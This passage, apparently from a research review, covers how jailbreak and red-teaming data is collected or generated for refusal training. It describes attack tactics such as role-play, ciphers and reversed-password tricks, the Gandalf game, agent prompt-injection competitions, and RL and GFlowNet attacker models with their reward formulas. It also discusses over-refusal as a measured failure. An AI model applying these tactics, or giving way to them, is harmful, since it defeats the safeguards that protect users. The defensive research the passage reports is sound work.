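Reviewers labelled the topics of 1,000 attacks. The most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and unethical but non-violent behaviour such as lying. Ganguli and colleagues saw no requests for malicious code, although the models had learned some Python. In their own informal tests, they found that asking the model to play a malevolent character worked. The released dataset contains no such role-play attacks, so a selection rule applied to it could not have chosen any.

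The data also depended on which models workers attacked. Nearly half of the attacks (17,739) were on one model whose only safeguard was a set of example conversations showing good behaviour. Only a fifth were on models that Anthropic had trained with reinforcement learning to be harmless. A plain request may be enough to get harmful output from a weakly protected model, so workers had little reason to invent jailbreaks.

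Even the success of an attack was hard to establish. When three reviewers rated the same conversations as the original worker on a five-point scale, their agreement was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised agreement to 0.49. A rule that picked the most successful attacks from this dataset would rely on those ratings.

### Writing examples against a retrained model

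In dynamic adversarial data collection, people write examples that a model gets wrong, the developer retrains the model on them, and people then attack the new version. Each round should direct people's effort toward the remaining weaknesses. The controlled experiments on this method used language-understanding tasks, where every example has a right answer, not refusal training.

Wallace and colleagues ran 20 rounds of data collection for *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), far more than the one to three of earlier work. Some writers worked without a model, some tried to fool a fixed model, and some tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after each round. By the end, models trained on examples written against the retrained model made 26% fewer errors on the study's own test set than models trained on examples written without a model. In the early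 rounds, though, the examples written without a model were more useful, and adversarial examples cost about twice as much. The adversarial data brought no gain on tests from other sources.

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) had already reported a less favourable result for a single round, from a randomized experiment. The experiment randomly assigned crowdworkers to three groups that wrote questions about Wikipedia passages. One group wrote them in the ordinary way, one tried to fool a model called BERT, and one tried to fool a different model. Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions, and those trying to fool a model earned another $0.15 for each success, which doubled their pay if all five questions succeeded.

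Kaushik and colleagues then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, with the same number of questions per passage in each set. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of all the questions the BERT group wrote, whether or not they fooled it, and the third was a random sample of ordinary questions. The table shows the average percentage of exactly correct answers on 12 outside datasets and, separately, on three older adversarial ones.

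| Trained model | Outside tests: ordinary | Outside tests: random attempts | Outside tests: successes only | Adversarial tests: ordinary | Adversarial tests: random attempts | Adversarial tests: successes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 33.2 | 30.2 | 23.4 | 17.7 | 19.5 | 16.9 |
| RoBERTa | 43.9 | 42.6 | 38.0 | 24.3 | 33.5 | 32.8 |
| ELECTRA | 35.9 | 34.5 | 29.5 | 20.6 | 24.0 | 20.6 |

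Training on adversarial questions improved results on adversarial tests but worsened them on outside tests. A second comparison is more relevant to selection because it tests keeping only the successful attempts, those the model got wrong, against a random sample of attempts from the same pool. Keeping only the successes did worse in all six cases, by almost 7 points for BERT on the outside tests.

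The bonus also changed what the workers asked about. BERT was probably good at questions about dates, and the workers seem to have noticed. Of 1,130 held-out questions from each set, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. A training set made of questions that fooled BERT therefore contained few questions of a type it could already answer.

A model trained only on the latest round of jailbreaks may lose its resistance to earlier ones, much as the image classifiers trained by Cai and colleagues lost their robustness to weak attacks. If a model resists role-play, for example, people paid per success will stop writing role-play attacks, so the latest round won't include them. Mixing in attacks from earlier rounds, including failed ones, is an easy precaution.

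### Tactics from ordinary users

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) uses attacks from people who had not been asked to attack a model. The researchers started with two public logs of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. They kept single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged, ran the prompts through Tulu2-7B, a lightly safety-trained model, and discarded those that did not draw a harmful response. This left about 16,850 prompts.

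They read about 200 of these and defined 35 tactics, such as inventing a fictional scenario. GPT-4 then separated each prompt into a plain request and the tactics added to it, extending the list of tactics where necessary. It found 105,438 instances of tactics. Merging those with similar definitions left 5,688 tactics, including opening with a content warning and using humour to disguise the harm.

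Each filter excluded some attacks. The moderation system could have missed a cipher that disguised both the prompt and the response. Jailbreaks spread over several messages were excluded from the start, as were those that failed against Tulu2-7B but might have worked on another model.

The second half of the method recombines the tactics that people supplied. GPT-4 wrote 50,050 plain harmful requests, then GPT-4 or Mixtral, an open model, rewrote them using two to seven randomly chosen tactics each. There are about 30 billion ways to choose even three tactics out of 5,688, so the supply of combinations is effectively unlimited. Two classifiers removed rewrites that had drifted off topic or lost their harmful intent. The resulting dataset is WildJailbreak, which Gupta and colleagues later mined for hard prompts and Cao and colleagues extended with other attack types.

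| Type of prompt | Number | Training response |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 50,050 | Refusal |
| Jailbreaks made from those requests | 82,728 | The same refusal |
| Plain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | 50,050 | Answer |
| Harmless look-alikes of jailbreaks | 78,706 | Answer |

### What each type of data contributed

WildTeaming tested the four types by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on 300,000 general instructions, with all refusals removed, and on up to 50,000 WildJailbreak examples of each type. The table gives attack success rates for plain harmful requests from HarmBench, for DAN ("Do Anything Now", a collection of jailbreak templates written by people) and for WildJailbreak's test prompts. The last two columns give the share of harmless prompts the model refused. All figures are percentages.

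| Safety data added | ASR, plain requests | ASR, DAN | ASR, WildJailbreak | Look-alikes refused, WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 66.0 | 71.0 | 0.8 | 8.4 |
| Older public datasets | 66.0 | 27.3 | 67.7 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| All four types | 3.1 | 14.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Both harmful types | 5.7 | 36.7 | 0.2 | 54.4 | 10.0 |
| Plain prompts, harmful and harmless | 1.9 | 43.7 | 57.5 | 1.2 | 6.4 |
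| Jailbreaks and look-alikes | 20.8 | 16.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| Jailbreaks only | 32.1 | 44.3 | 1.0 | 54.8 | 7.2 |

Training on jailbreaks alone nearly eliminated successful attacks from WildJailbreak itself, but 44.3% of the DAN attacks still worked. Adding harmless look-alikes, which also reduced over-refusal, lowered DAN's success rate to 16.0%. A likely reason is that a model trained only on jailbreaks can learn to refuse anything in WildJailbreak's style, which doesn't help against templates in other styles. When harmless prompts share that style, the model has to learn to recognize the harmful request inside. The larger amount of data may also explain some of the improvement.

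Training on plain requests gave almost no protection against WildJailbreak attacks here (57.5%), but training on only 15 plain requests made Obidov and colleagues' chat models resist most jailbreaks. This is probably because the chat models already refused harmful requests, while Llama-2-7B was a base model with no refusal training.

XSTest barely detected the over-refusal. In the two rows where the model refused more than half of the jailbreak look-alikes, its refusal rate on XSTest was 10.0% and 7.2%, close to the 8.4% for the model trained without any safety data. A low refusal rate on XSTest is therefore poor evidence that a model will answer harmless role-play prompts.

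The amount of data also mattered. Adding 2,000 WildJailbreak examples made the model much safer, but it needed up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general instructions, to average above 95% across its rates of responding safely to harmful prompts and answering harmless ones.

### WildJailbreak since its release

WildJailbreak has become a standard dataset for open safety training. It is part of the safety data for Tülu 3, an openly documented family of chat models. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), removing the safety data from fine-tuning lowered safety scores and left most other skills roughly the same. In *EASE*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak through a small model and used 1,500 of those it failed to refuse to teach it when to reason about safety before answering.

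Such heavy use makes WildJailbreak less valuable as a test. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured how vulnerable models were to each of 3,212 jailbreaks, then replaced Tülu 3's safety data with another safety dataset in fine-tuning. This greatly changed which WildJailbreak prompts worked. For those prompts, the correlation between the two versions' vulnerabilities was 0.46 lower than between models trained separately on Tülu 3's data. For jailbreaks written by people, the correlation was 0.05 higher.

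The removed data included WildJailbreak's training prompts, so it is plausible that training on them mostly fixes weaknesses to similar prompts. But a correlation shows only whether the model remains weakest against the same prompts, and training could have made every human-written jailbreak less effective without changing which ones worked best. The researchers also split the results by source only after seeing the data, and they tried just one replacement dataset, on three base models.

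WildGuardMix, the other dataset in Gupta and colleagues' tests, shares WildChat as a source with WildJailbreak, so a detector trained on one may recognize the style of the other. To check for this, *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested a detector on 412 WildJailbreak prompts that shared little wording with WildGuardMix and used techniques absent from it. The detector did only modestly worse on these prompts than on the full test. It is less clear whether a chat model's refusals would hold up equally well, because a detector only has to classify the prompt.

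### Games and competitions

Researchers can use a game to collect attacks without paying for each one. In Gandalf, an online game run by the security company Lakera, players try to make a chatbot reveal a secret password. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) released 279,000 of the players' attacks. An attack succeeds if the player obtains the password, so labeling it does not require anyone to judge what is harmful.

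The Gandalf prompts are less varied than their number suggests. Pfister and colleagues divide an attack into a payload, what the attacker wants done, and a trigger, the technique for getting the model to do it. In Gandalf the triggers vary, but the payload is always to reveal the password. Players also see the chatbot's response to each attempt before writing the next, so many of the prompts are probably small revisions of earlier ones. Removing near-duplicates, or taking only a few attempts from each player, would give a better estimate of the number of distinct attacks.

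A developer could attach Gandalf's triggers to harmful requests, as WildTeaming does with its tactics, but some would no longer serve their purpose. For example, asking for a password spelled backwards may get the password past a filter that looks for the exact word, but this trick is less useful for extracting a page of instructions.

Public competitions have moved on to attacking agents, which are models that can use tools such as email and web browsers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports attack success rates near 100% across a range of models and settings. The attacks include prompt injections, whose instructions may be harmless in themselves, so it is unclear how useful these attacks are for refusal training.

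*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later competition whose organizers shared attacks for robustness research. They gave each participating laboratory all the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. They also built a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks covering 41 harmful behaviours. After removing duplicates, they sampled at most nine attacks for each combination of model and behaviour so that the easiest targets would not dominate. The same cap would suit a training set, but it cannot supply examples for combinations where no attack succeeded. The competition did not train models on the attacks, so it provides training material but does not measure how well such training would carry over to a new family.

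### Wrong labels

Selection rules usually assume that the labels are correct. Kumar and colleagues found that they could not rely on the labels in two widely used preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, when they prepared the training data for Staged-Competence. Each pair in these datasets has a "chosen" response, which annotators preferred, and a "rejected" one. GPT-4o-mini, used as the judge, classified 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF as safe. Kumar and colleagues kept only the 10,931 pairs, out of 92,840, that had a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one.

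Their counts also make it possible to work out roughly how the two kinds of error overlap.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Fully reversed pairs are rare. Most pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF contain two unsafe responses, because the annotators marked the safer one even when neither was safe. In HH-RLHF, most pairs contain two safe responses, and the preference often reflects helpfulness. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asks for a senator's home address. The chosen response is "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected one is a refusal. Neither reveals the address, but training on the pair would still teach the model to prefer going along with the request.

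These labels are wrong for refusal training, but they are not random mistakes. *CourtGuard* (2026) also disagreed with many PKU-SafeRLHF labels and traced this to different safety policies. In one common case, PKU-SafeRLHF's annotators could accept a neutrally worded response with facts that could help someone do harm, which a stricter policy would reject.

The judge agreed with human annotators on 93% of 200 responses, and in 13 of its 14 errors it called an unsafe response safe. Excessive strictness is therefore unlikely to explain the PKU-SafeRLHF figure, but the HH-RLHF figure may be too high. Of the 100 responses in the check that the judge called safe, 13 were unsafe. At that rate, the true share of rejected responses that are safe would be about 76%. Some of the "safe" responses in the cleaned dataset may also be harmful.

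Errors on this scale can easily outweigh the benefit of a good selection rule. A developer who fine-tuned on the chosen responses from 1,000 random PKU-SafeRLHF pairs would train on about 820 unsafe responses. The WildTeaming results probably contain an example of this problem. Adding the "older public datasets" (HH-RLHF, Safe-RLHF and DAN) raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 59.1% to 66.0%. *WildTeaming at Scale* suggests that the preferred responses were better than the alternatives but not good enough to imitate. By comparison, the core set chosen from Mistral-7B's activations beat random choice by about two percentage points.

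Selection can also concentrate labeling errors. Suppose 200 of 10,000 examples are mislabeled, and a fairly good model has its highest losses on those 200 because it predicts the correct labels. A developer who trains on the 500 examples with the highest loss will include all 200, or 40% of the training set, while a random 500 would include about ten.

Selecting prompts by classifier uncertainty has a similar problem, because a well-trained classifier should be unsure about prompts on which people disagree. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, 2022) studied AFLite, a method that filters out easy examples, and found that it kept a disproportionate number of examples with low agreement among annotators.

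The effect of a reversed label, where the refusal is marked as rejected and the harmful response as chosen, depends on which model scores the pair. Kumar and colleagues count a pair as hard if the model's own response is closer to the rejected response than to the chosen one. A reversed pair therefore scores as hard if the model already refuses, and training on the hardest pairs would favour it. The same pair scores as easy if the model has no refusal training, because the model's harmful response resembles the chosen one. An easy-to-hard schedule would then repeat the bad pair more often than most others. Cleaning the labels before scoring avoids both problems.

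Pairing known harmful requests with stock refusals removes the risk of a bad training response, but the prompts can still be mislabelled. Piet and colleagues reviewed 2,674 distinct prompts in JailbreakHub, a collection from online forums and similar sources, and found that only 938 were jailbreaks that would work with other harmful requests. The rest included one-off role-plays, harmful requests with no jailbreak, harmless prompts, and instructions for the user.

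Success labels are also doubtful. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) rechecked responses labeled as successful jailbreaks in several datasets, including WildGuardMix. Its automated evaluator rejected some as factually wrong or irrelevant to the request, but nobody independently determined which label was right. A developer who selects jailbreaks by success rate could choose prompts that consistently produce wrong or irrelevant answers.

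### People and automated methods side by side

The WildTeaming researchers compared their human tactics with automated methods on 159 harmful requests. To measure variety, they gave each method 30 tries per request and calculated

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{30}^{\times 5} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \mathrm{ASR}_{30}^{@i}$$

where ASR@i is the share of requests for which the method found at least i different successful attacks. A method that always finds one attack and never a second scores 20%. Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds the text, so ordinary prose scores low.

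| Method | ASR, Vicuna-7B | Variety score, Vicuna-7B | ASR, GPT-4 | Variety score, GPT-4 | Perplexity, Vicuna-7B attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildTeaming | 93.1% | 88.1% | 79.9% | 60.1% | 8.7 |
| PAIR | 94.3% | 59.5% | 78.6% | 44.9% | 9.4 |
| AutoDAN | 89.3% | 19.4% | – | – | 13.7 |
| GCG | 89.9% | – | – | – | 4,063 |

The methods have similar success rates, but AutoDAN almost never found a second attack, and PAIR found several much less often than WildTeaming did. GCG was too slow to include in the variety test because producing 30 candidates for one request would have taken about 15 hours on a high-end GPU. Its gibberish suffixes are also nothing like what ordinary users write.

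WildTeaming had an advantage in this test because it draws new tactics for every attempt, while PAIR keeps revising the same prompt. WildTeaming is also partly automated, so the result shows that tactics from people can give an automated method more variety, but not how attacks written entirely by people would compare.

GPT-4 found 510 different tactics in 666 human-written DAN prompts and 162 in 400 PAIR prompts, but only 66 in 500 HH-RLHF prompts, which people also wrote. The DAN writers were trying to get past a chatbot's refusals, so they had reason to combine tactics. Their prompts averaged 6.6 tactics each, compared with fewer than two in HH-RLHF. The writers' goal seems to matter more than whether they were human.

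*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared manual and automated attempts at the same security challenges and found that automation succeeded more often on most of them. Automation did best on tasks that required systematic search, while people sometimes did better on tasks that required a new idea. Users who write scripts may also be more skilled, which could explain part of the gap.

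*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why an average success rate can understate the threat from human attackers. Most entries in an open competition may come from beginners or from players who resubmit the same prompt, which lowers the average without making the best players less dangerous. Automated methods often make orders of magnitude more attempts, and each one costs far less, so comparing the two by attempts favours people, while comparing them by money or time may favour automation.

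## Automated attackers that keep looking for new weaknesses

PAIR and GCG start a new search for every harmful request. Developers can instead train a language model to write attacks, and it can then produce thousands of them with little compute. They can also reward this attacker for writing the kinds of adversarial examples they want, instead of selecting examples from a fixed pool.

### The attacker–victim loop

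The training loop has three models. The attacker writes a prompt x, the victim writes a response y, and a harm classifier estimates the probability that the response is harmful. That probability is the attacker's reward, and reinforcement learning makes prompts with high rewards more likely. The usual objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta,\; y \sim p_\phi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[p_\psi(\text{harmful} \mid x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

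Here p_θ is the attacker, p_φ is the victim and p_ψ is the classifier. The last term, weighted by β, penalizes moving away from the original attacker p_ref, which helps keep the prompts readable.

The reward itself does not encourage the attacker to vary its prompts. Once it has found a prompt that earns 0.95, writing a different one that earns 0.90 lowers its average reward. *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) trained an attacker against the small chat model Gemma-2b with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. The attacker learned to write almost the same prompt every time. That prompt worked on Gemma 98% of the time but never worked on nine of the ten other models. An attacker trained with PPO, a more advanced algorithm, and a bonus for novel prompts found nothing that worked on Gemma.

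A high success rate can hide this repetition. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, found that 92% of 1,024 prompts from a PPO attacker succeeded against a small Qwen model. When they counted each group of similar prompts as one attack, only three attacks remained. A victim trained on those prompts would train on variants of the same few attacks hundreds of times.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

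A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. If three prompts had rewards of 6, 3 and 1, a reward maximizer would settle on the first, while a GFlowNet would write them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Lee and colleagues applied this method to red-teaming. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, use a slightly simpler reward:

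$$R(x) = p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[p_\psi(\text{harmful} \mid x, y)\big]\right)$$

The first factor favours natural-sounding prompts and the second favours harmful responses. With β at 0.1, a prompt that scores 0.9 for harm should appear about 2.7 times as often as an equally natural one that scores 0.8, and 55 times as often as one that scores 0.5. Training minimizes the trajectory balance loss:

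$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \big(\log Z + \log p_\theta(x) - \log R(x)\big)^2$$

The learned number Z estimates the total reward of all possible prompts. When the loss is zero for every prompt, the attacker writes prompt x with probability R(x)/Z. If the attacker writes a prompt more often than that, minimizing the loss lowers the prompt's probability, even if the prompt succeeds every time.

In theory, the distribution that maximizes the ordinary objective is also proportional to this R(x), but the two methods search for it differently. PPO learns from prompts that the current attacker writes, so once the attacker has narrowed to a few prompts, PPO rarely trains on any others. A GFlowNet can also learn from stored prompts, which keeps earlier discoveries in its training data.

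Only 12% of the GFlowNet attacker's prompts succeeded against Gemma, perhaps because a safety-trained model gives the attacker few rewards to learn from. Lee and colleagues therefore collected the successful prompts found during training and taught a fresh attacker to imitate them, which raised the success rate to 85%. With Llama 2 as the victim, this second stage added two hours to a run of almost 42.

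They then fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma to refuse 1,024 prompts from each of six attackers, and tested every copy against all six. The two-stage attacker's success rate fell to 3.8% on the copy trained on its prompts, but stayed between 81% and 92% on the others. Lee and colleagues also report that training on its prompts protected Gemma against the other reinforcement learning attackers, but the REINFORCE and PPO attacks scored 0% against all six copies, so those results can't be used to compare the training sets. Prompts that a language model wrote after seeing five harmful requests give a more useful comparison. They succeeded 1.7% of the time after training on the two-stage attacker's prompts, and 15% to 19% after training on most of the other sets.

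### Retraining the victim during the search

A GFlowNet attacker can still get stuck on one subject. Against a small Qwen model, the examples that Yun and colleagues print from a GFlowNet attacker all ask how to find out where someone lives. Their method, Active Attacks, makes such prompts stop working:

1. The attacker trains against the victim for 1,000 steps, and every prompt that draws a sufficiently harmful response goes into a collection.
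2. The victim writes a refusal for each collected prompt, following an instruction to refuse, and trains on these pairs.
3. The attacker returns to its original weights, with an empty store of past prompts, and starts again on the retrained victim.
4. After 5,000 steps and four rounds of retraining, a new attacker learns to imitate the successful prompts from every round. The final refusal training uses 1,024 prompts sampled from this attacker.

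This is a form of active learning in which the attacker writes new examples that target the victim model's current weaknesses, instead of a selection rule picking examples from a fixed pool. The attacker also doesn't depend on an outdated list of failures, because a prompt stops receiving a high reward once the victim learns to refuse it.

The search tends to move from easy attacks to hard ones without anyone ranking them. Suppose privacy prompts score 0.9 for harm and hateful prompts score 0.5. At first, the attacker should write a given privacy prompt 55 times as often as an equally natural hateful one. If retraining lowers the privacy score to 0.1, the attacker should instead write the hateful prompt 55 times as often. This order affects which attacks the search finds, but the final refusal training mixes prompts from all the rounds, so it doesn't follow a curriculum from easy to hard.

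The table gives defence rates, the percentage of attacks that did not draw a harmful response, averaged over four victim models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Every training set has 1,024 prompts. The second column averages over six attackers, and the other columns show results for the four that used reinforcement learning.

| Source of training prompts | All six attackers | REINFORCE | PPO with novelty | GFlowNet | Active Attacks |
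|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 39.59 | 7.85 | 18.48 | 3.45 | 11.25 |
| REINFORCE | 81.48 | 99.98 | 82.96 | 62.85 | 45.04 |
| PPO with novelty | 82.86 | 86.56 | 100.00 | 60.83 | 51.47 |
| GFlowNet | 91.00 | 93.39 | 83.56 | 97.89 | 71.86 |
| Active Attacks | 99.71 | 100.00 | 99.28 | 99.76 | 99.56 |

Active Attacks raised the average defence rate from 91.00% with GFlowNet training to 99.71%, and the extra retraining added only 78 minutes, about 6%, to a 22.5-hour GFlowNet run. These averages understate the advantage of Active Attacks because they include two weak attackers that the untrained victim models already blocked about 98% of the time, as well as each method's defence against its own attacks. Without these, the averages are 82.9% for GFlowNet training and 99.7% for Active Attacks.

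A cross-attack test trains one victim on each attacker's prompts, then attacks each victim with the other attacker's prompts. On the smallest Qwen model, 31.28% of Active Attacks prompts succeeded against the victim trained on GFlowNet prompts, while 0.07% of GFlowNet prompts succeeded against the victim trained on Active Attacks prompts. This suggests that the Active Attacks prompts cover most of what the GFlowNet attacker finds, but not the other way round.

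Yun and colleagues describe this as a more than 400-fold gain, but that ratio is unstable because the smaller number is close to zero. Averaged over the four victims, the rates are 28.1% and 0.24%, a ratio of about 117. The 31.28% also has a standard deviation of 25.5 points over three runs.

Active Attacks prompts found with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model also helped to protect larger models. Yun and colleagues trained nine models with up to 70 billion parameters on these prompts, and all had defence rates above 97%. Llama-3.3-70B had a rate of 99.3%, compared with 70.5% when it was trained on GFlowNet prompts. However, all the test prompts came from attackers trained against the small model, so these results do not show how well the larger models would resist an attacker trained against them.

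### Comparing prompts in pairs

Kwon and colleagues attribute some of the repetition in GFlowNet attacks to errors in estimating Z. Their method, Stable-GFlowNet, compares two prompts at a time, so that Z cancels out:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_1, x_2) = \left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_1)}{p_\theta(x_2)} - \log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right]^2$$

If one prompt has twice the reward of another, the loss is zero when the attacker writes the first prompt twice as often. The method skips pairs with nearly equal rewards, since the difference may be noise. It also gives no reward to prompts whose seven least likely tokens are too improbable on average, which excludes gibberish but still allows an occasional rare word.

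Stable-GFlowNet produced 134 distinct attacks out of 1,024 prompts, compared with about 18 for the ordinary GFlowNet, and both succeeded more than 92% of the time. In the cross-attack test, 22.53% of Stable-GFlowNet's prompts succeeded against a victim trained on GFlowNet prompts, while 0.03% of GFlowNet's prompts succeeded against a victim trained on Stable-GFlowNet prompts. Kwon and colleagues do not compare Stable-GFlowNet with Active Attacks.

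The gibberish filter accounts for much of the gain. With the ordinary loss, replacing the usual reward with the filtered one raised the number of distinct attacks from 14 to 67. Switching to the pairwise loss raised it to 108, and also skipping near-ties raised it to 121. Replacing Z with an average over the batch worked about as well as the pairwise loss (106), but only a method that compares pairs can skip near-ties.

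### Variety of topic and variety of technique

A victim that resists one of these attackers may still be vulnerable to a new jailbreak family, because the attackers have so much in common. In Yun and colleagues' main comparison, every attacker starts from the same Qwen model, and one classifier, Llama Guard 2, supplies the rewards and scores the final test. The attackers' prompts have at most 20 tokens, too few for a long role-play scenario or a cipher with worked examples. The printed examples from Active Attacks cover six of the classifier's 11 harm categories, but most are short, plain questions that vary much more in topic than in technique.

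Many of these prompts are not jailbreaks in the usual sense. The untrained victims blocked 98% of the prompts from an attacker that imitated public datasets of harmful requests, but only 3% of those from the GFlowNet attacker. This is probably because the victims already refused blatant requests, so the attacker learned to write borderline ones that the victims answer and the classifier labels harmful. This could also explain why the prompts transfer so well to other models. Lee and colleagues found that 65% of the prompts from an attacker trained against Llama 2 drew harmful responses from GPT-4o.

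Some of these disagreements between victim and classifier are the classifier's mistakes. One of the successful attacks listed by Yun and colleagues is a question about how doctors treat tetanus, which Llama Guard 2 flagged as specialized advice. Training a model to refuse that question would make the model worse. Lee and colleagues found that a hate-speech classifier they used for the reward gave high harm scores even when Llama 2 had refused the request. Kwon and colleagues checked for such errors by rescoring Stable-GFlowNet's attacks with a second classifier, ShieldGemma, which counted 94% as successful. But two classifiers can both be too strict about the same borderline question.

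Over-refusal is therefore an obvious risk, and none of the three papers measures it. They report general tests such as MMLU, where scores changed by less than half a point, but multiple-choice questions are even less likely than XSTest to reveal refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

The most different attacker in Kwon and colleagues' comparison is Rainbow Teaming, which works through a fixed grid of topics and styles. Its success rate fell from 66% to 0.2% after training on Stable-GFlowNet prompts and to 0.3% after training on ordinary GFlowNet prompts, so the extra variety brought no clear benefit here. Both training sets also included public harmful requests, which may have provided some of the protection.

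None of the three papers tests its trained models on an outside jailbreak benchmark or compares them with models trained on randomly chosen jailbreak prompts. A developer could draw 1,024 prompts at random from WildJailbreak in seconds, so a day spent training an attacker is worthwhile only if the attacker's prompts give better protection.

### Training attacker and defender together

Two papers on training both models together do report results on outside jailbreaks and over-refusal. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) describe AdvGame, a method that updates both the attacker and the defender (their term for the victim) at every step. The attacker rewrites plain harmful and harmless requests from WildJailbreak, and the defender responds. A judge compares pairs of responses, and both models learn from its preferences through a form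 of DPO.

The attacker earns a reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or avoids answering a harmless one. The reward for harmless requests encourages the attacker to write ones that look harmful, which expose over-refusal. If the attacker's reward were simply the reverse of the defender's, the attacker could succeed by making the defender produce nonsense. A separate check rejects rewrites that change the meaning of the request.

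*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) alternates between training the attacker and training the defender. The attacker first learns 20 known rewriting strategies, including role-play and persuasion, and later combines some of them, for example by writing a role-play prompt in French. Both papers use separate models for the two roles because a single model would have to learn to write attacks and refuse them at the same time. Other methods use one model for both. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) and *Disentangling Intent from Role* (2026) also use self-play, the latter to keep models safe across personas.

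The table shows percentages before and after training. The two papers use different judges, so small differences between them mean little.

| Method and defender | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, DAN | ASR, WildGuardTest | Look-alikes refused, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6 → 8.5 | 36.3 → 10.3 | 38.6 → 1.2 | 0.0 → 5.6 |
| AdvGame, Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6 → 6.4 | 49.3 → 42.0 | 29.7 → 2.1 | 1.2 → 30.1 |
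| MAGIC, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 → 19.8 | 32.7 → 4.3 | 36.5 → 2.3 | 0.8 → 3.2 |
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5-14B | 58.3 → 7.6 | 17.3 → 0.3 | 22.8 → 0.9 | 0.0 → 5.6 |
| MAGIC, Llama-3.1-8B | 65.9 → 14.7 | 51.7 → 5.0 | 18.7 → 1.2 | 0.8 → 3.2 |

Most of these improvements are large, and over-refusal stayed low for every model except Llama trained with AdvGame. That model also remained vulnerable to DAN's role-play templates, although the attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell by 52 points. WildJailbreak is the less independent test, because both methods take their plain requests from it and AdvGame also uses some of its jailbreaks for validation. DAN is not fully independent of MAGIC either, because MAGIC's attacker can write role-play prompts from the start.

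GCG is closer to a held-out family because, unlike both attackers, it does not produce readable text. The next table gives attack success rates on HarmBench requests for Qwen2.5-7B, with each attack run directly against the trained defender.

| Attack | AdvGame, before → after | MAGIC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0 → 7.2 | 44.4 → 25.3 |
| TAP | 48.8 → 10.0 | 63.8 → 35.6 |
| GCG | 61.6 → 25.3 | 43.9 → 11.3 |

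Both methods gave substantial protection against GCG, so some robustness carried over to a different kind of attack. AdvGame did much better against PAIR and TAP, which, like its own attacker, rewrite requests in readable language. MAGIC's results are weaker here than in the first table. These attacks are stronger because they adapt to the defender. The judge also differs: GPT-4o judged these attacks, while Qwen3Guard, which supplied the rewards during training, judged the earlier tests. AutoDAN-Turbo, another automated attack, succeeded in 55% of attempts against MAGIC, down from 75% before training. When a separate multi-turn attacker could try ten strategies per request, at least one worked for 85% of requests, down from 95%.

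Wen and colleagues also prove that a defender at a certain equilibrium of the game responds safely to every possible prompt. This equilibrium requires the defender to respond optimally even to prompts the attacker never writes. In practice, training covers only the prompts the attacker does write, so the proof does not guarantee robustness to a family of prompts that the attacker never discovers.

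### Does the attacker need to keep learning?

Paulus and colleagues tested whether the attacker needs to keep learning by training a Qwen defender against one that had learned only the required output format. Attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 69.6% to 16.6% with this fixed attacker, and to 8.5% with an attacker that kept learning. On DAN, it fell from 36.3% to 15.0% and 10.3%, respectively. Most of the improvement therefore did not require the attacker to keep learning. The type of judge had a larger effect. When the judge scored each response separately instead of comparing two, attack success on WildJailbreak was 30.8%, even with the learning attacker.

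In Wen and colleagues' version of the experiment, the defender trained against the learning attacker let through more attacks but refused fewer harmless prompts. All figures are percentages for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Attacker during training | ASR, WildJailbreak | Look-alikes refused, WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker, plain harmful requests only | 12.7 | 50.4 | 0.4 |
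| Base model without attack training | 8.0 | 12.4 | 11.2 |
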